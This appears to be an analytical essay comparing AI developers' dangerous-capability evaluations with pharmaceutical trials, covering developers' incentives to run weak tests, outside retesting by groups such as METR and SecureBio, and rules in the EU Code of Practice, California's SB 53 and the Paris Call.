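AI developers sometimes gain from reporting dangerous capabilities. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. This means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model the same day, with stronger safeguards.

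An AI developer can sometimes benefit from an alarming test result, whereas a drug company could not advertise that its product was highly toxic. A model that can find security flaws is valuable to people who defend computer systems, so reporting that ability can help sell the model. It may also make the developer look responsible, or encourage rules that burden its rivals. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to run a weak test when a bad result would stop a release, and least tempted when it would only require safeguards they already have.

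Whether a weak test helps the developer also depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly critical because it could not rule the danger out. Under that rule a weak test doesn't help the developer, just as a small trial didn't help a company under the FDA's 2008 limits for diabetes drugs. Anthropic bore less of the burden in its CB-2 decisions, since it judged its models to be below the threshold while admitting that it was unsure.

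Outsiders can also retest a released model within days, much faster than anyone outside a drug company could repeat VIGOR. This gives developers a reason to be careful, because outsiders may soon contradict a reassuring result. But outsiders usually get the public version, which has safeguards, and need the developer's help to test the model without those safeguards. By the time they find a problem, people may already be using the model. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

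A regulator makes a single decision about whether to approve a drug, whereas an AI developer makes a series of its own decisions about whether to use a model internally, whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. The developer can change these decisions later, so one based on a mistaken test is easier to correct than a mistaken drug approval. But the developer also designs and interprets the test, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

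Trials with people cost much more to repeat than tests of a model working alone. METR says that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year. That cost is little more than a twentieth of the average for a late-stage drug trial. But developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests that developers share the cost of running such trials perhaps twice a year, on several models at once, and use the results to check the quicker tests they run on each release.

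The largest difference is that a drug trial usually estimates the average effect in patients, who want the drug to work safely, while a danger test has to account for the most capable person who might misuse the model, with tools that others may build after its release. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case. An average gain of zero among novices can hide a large gain for the few people who may matter most.

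### Do outsiders get the same results?

Nobody seems to have systematically compared developers' tests for dangerous capabilities with tests run by outsiders, as Lundh and colleagues did for drug trials. The evidence consists of individual cases.

Some outside tests agree with the developer's own results. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of how much Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research were consistent with its own assessment, and that outside tests of Opus 5.5 were too. Anthropic did not report a comparable outside test of Mythos 5.1's biological capabilities, although it was less certain about those. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November system card for Anthropic's newest model, which again includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

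Other outside tests have been less favorable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The model responded correctly to 99 percent of the safe requests. The test measured safeguards, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's measurements of what the model can do.

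METR and SecureBio depend on developers for early access, so a tester that wants to be invited back may hesitate to be harsh. SecureBio's published figure suggests that testers don't always hold back. Funding can also be a complication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for Active Site's trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

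The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more independent of developers' commercial interests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing chemistry and biology protocols, using tasks that AISI chose. But the results can't show whether developers' tests are biased, because AISI's tasks differ from the ones developers use.

A proper comparison would be much easier to run for AI models than for drugs. A developer and an outside group could each design a set-up for the same model and tasks, and a third group could run both and publish every score. If the outsiders' set-ups regularly produced higher scores on tests for dangerous capabilities but not on ordinary tests, that would be good evidence that developers were holding back on the dangerous ones. The organisers could automate the tests and so repeat the comparison for every major model at modest cost.

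### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting standards for test design. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to elicit a model's capabilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and to match the effort a realistic attacker could make. They also promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they search and can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

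California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

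Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a political declaration of November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make developers' and outsiders' results easier to compare. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

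None of the three specifies how many people an uplift study needs, which comparator it should use, or whether a written exam can substitute for laboratory work. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. Such a rule would produce more studies, but each developer could still choose ten participants and an easy comparator unless the regulator also set design standards.
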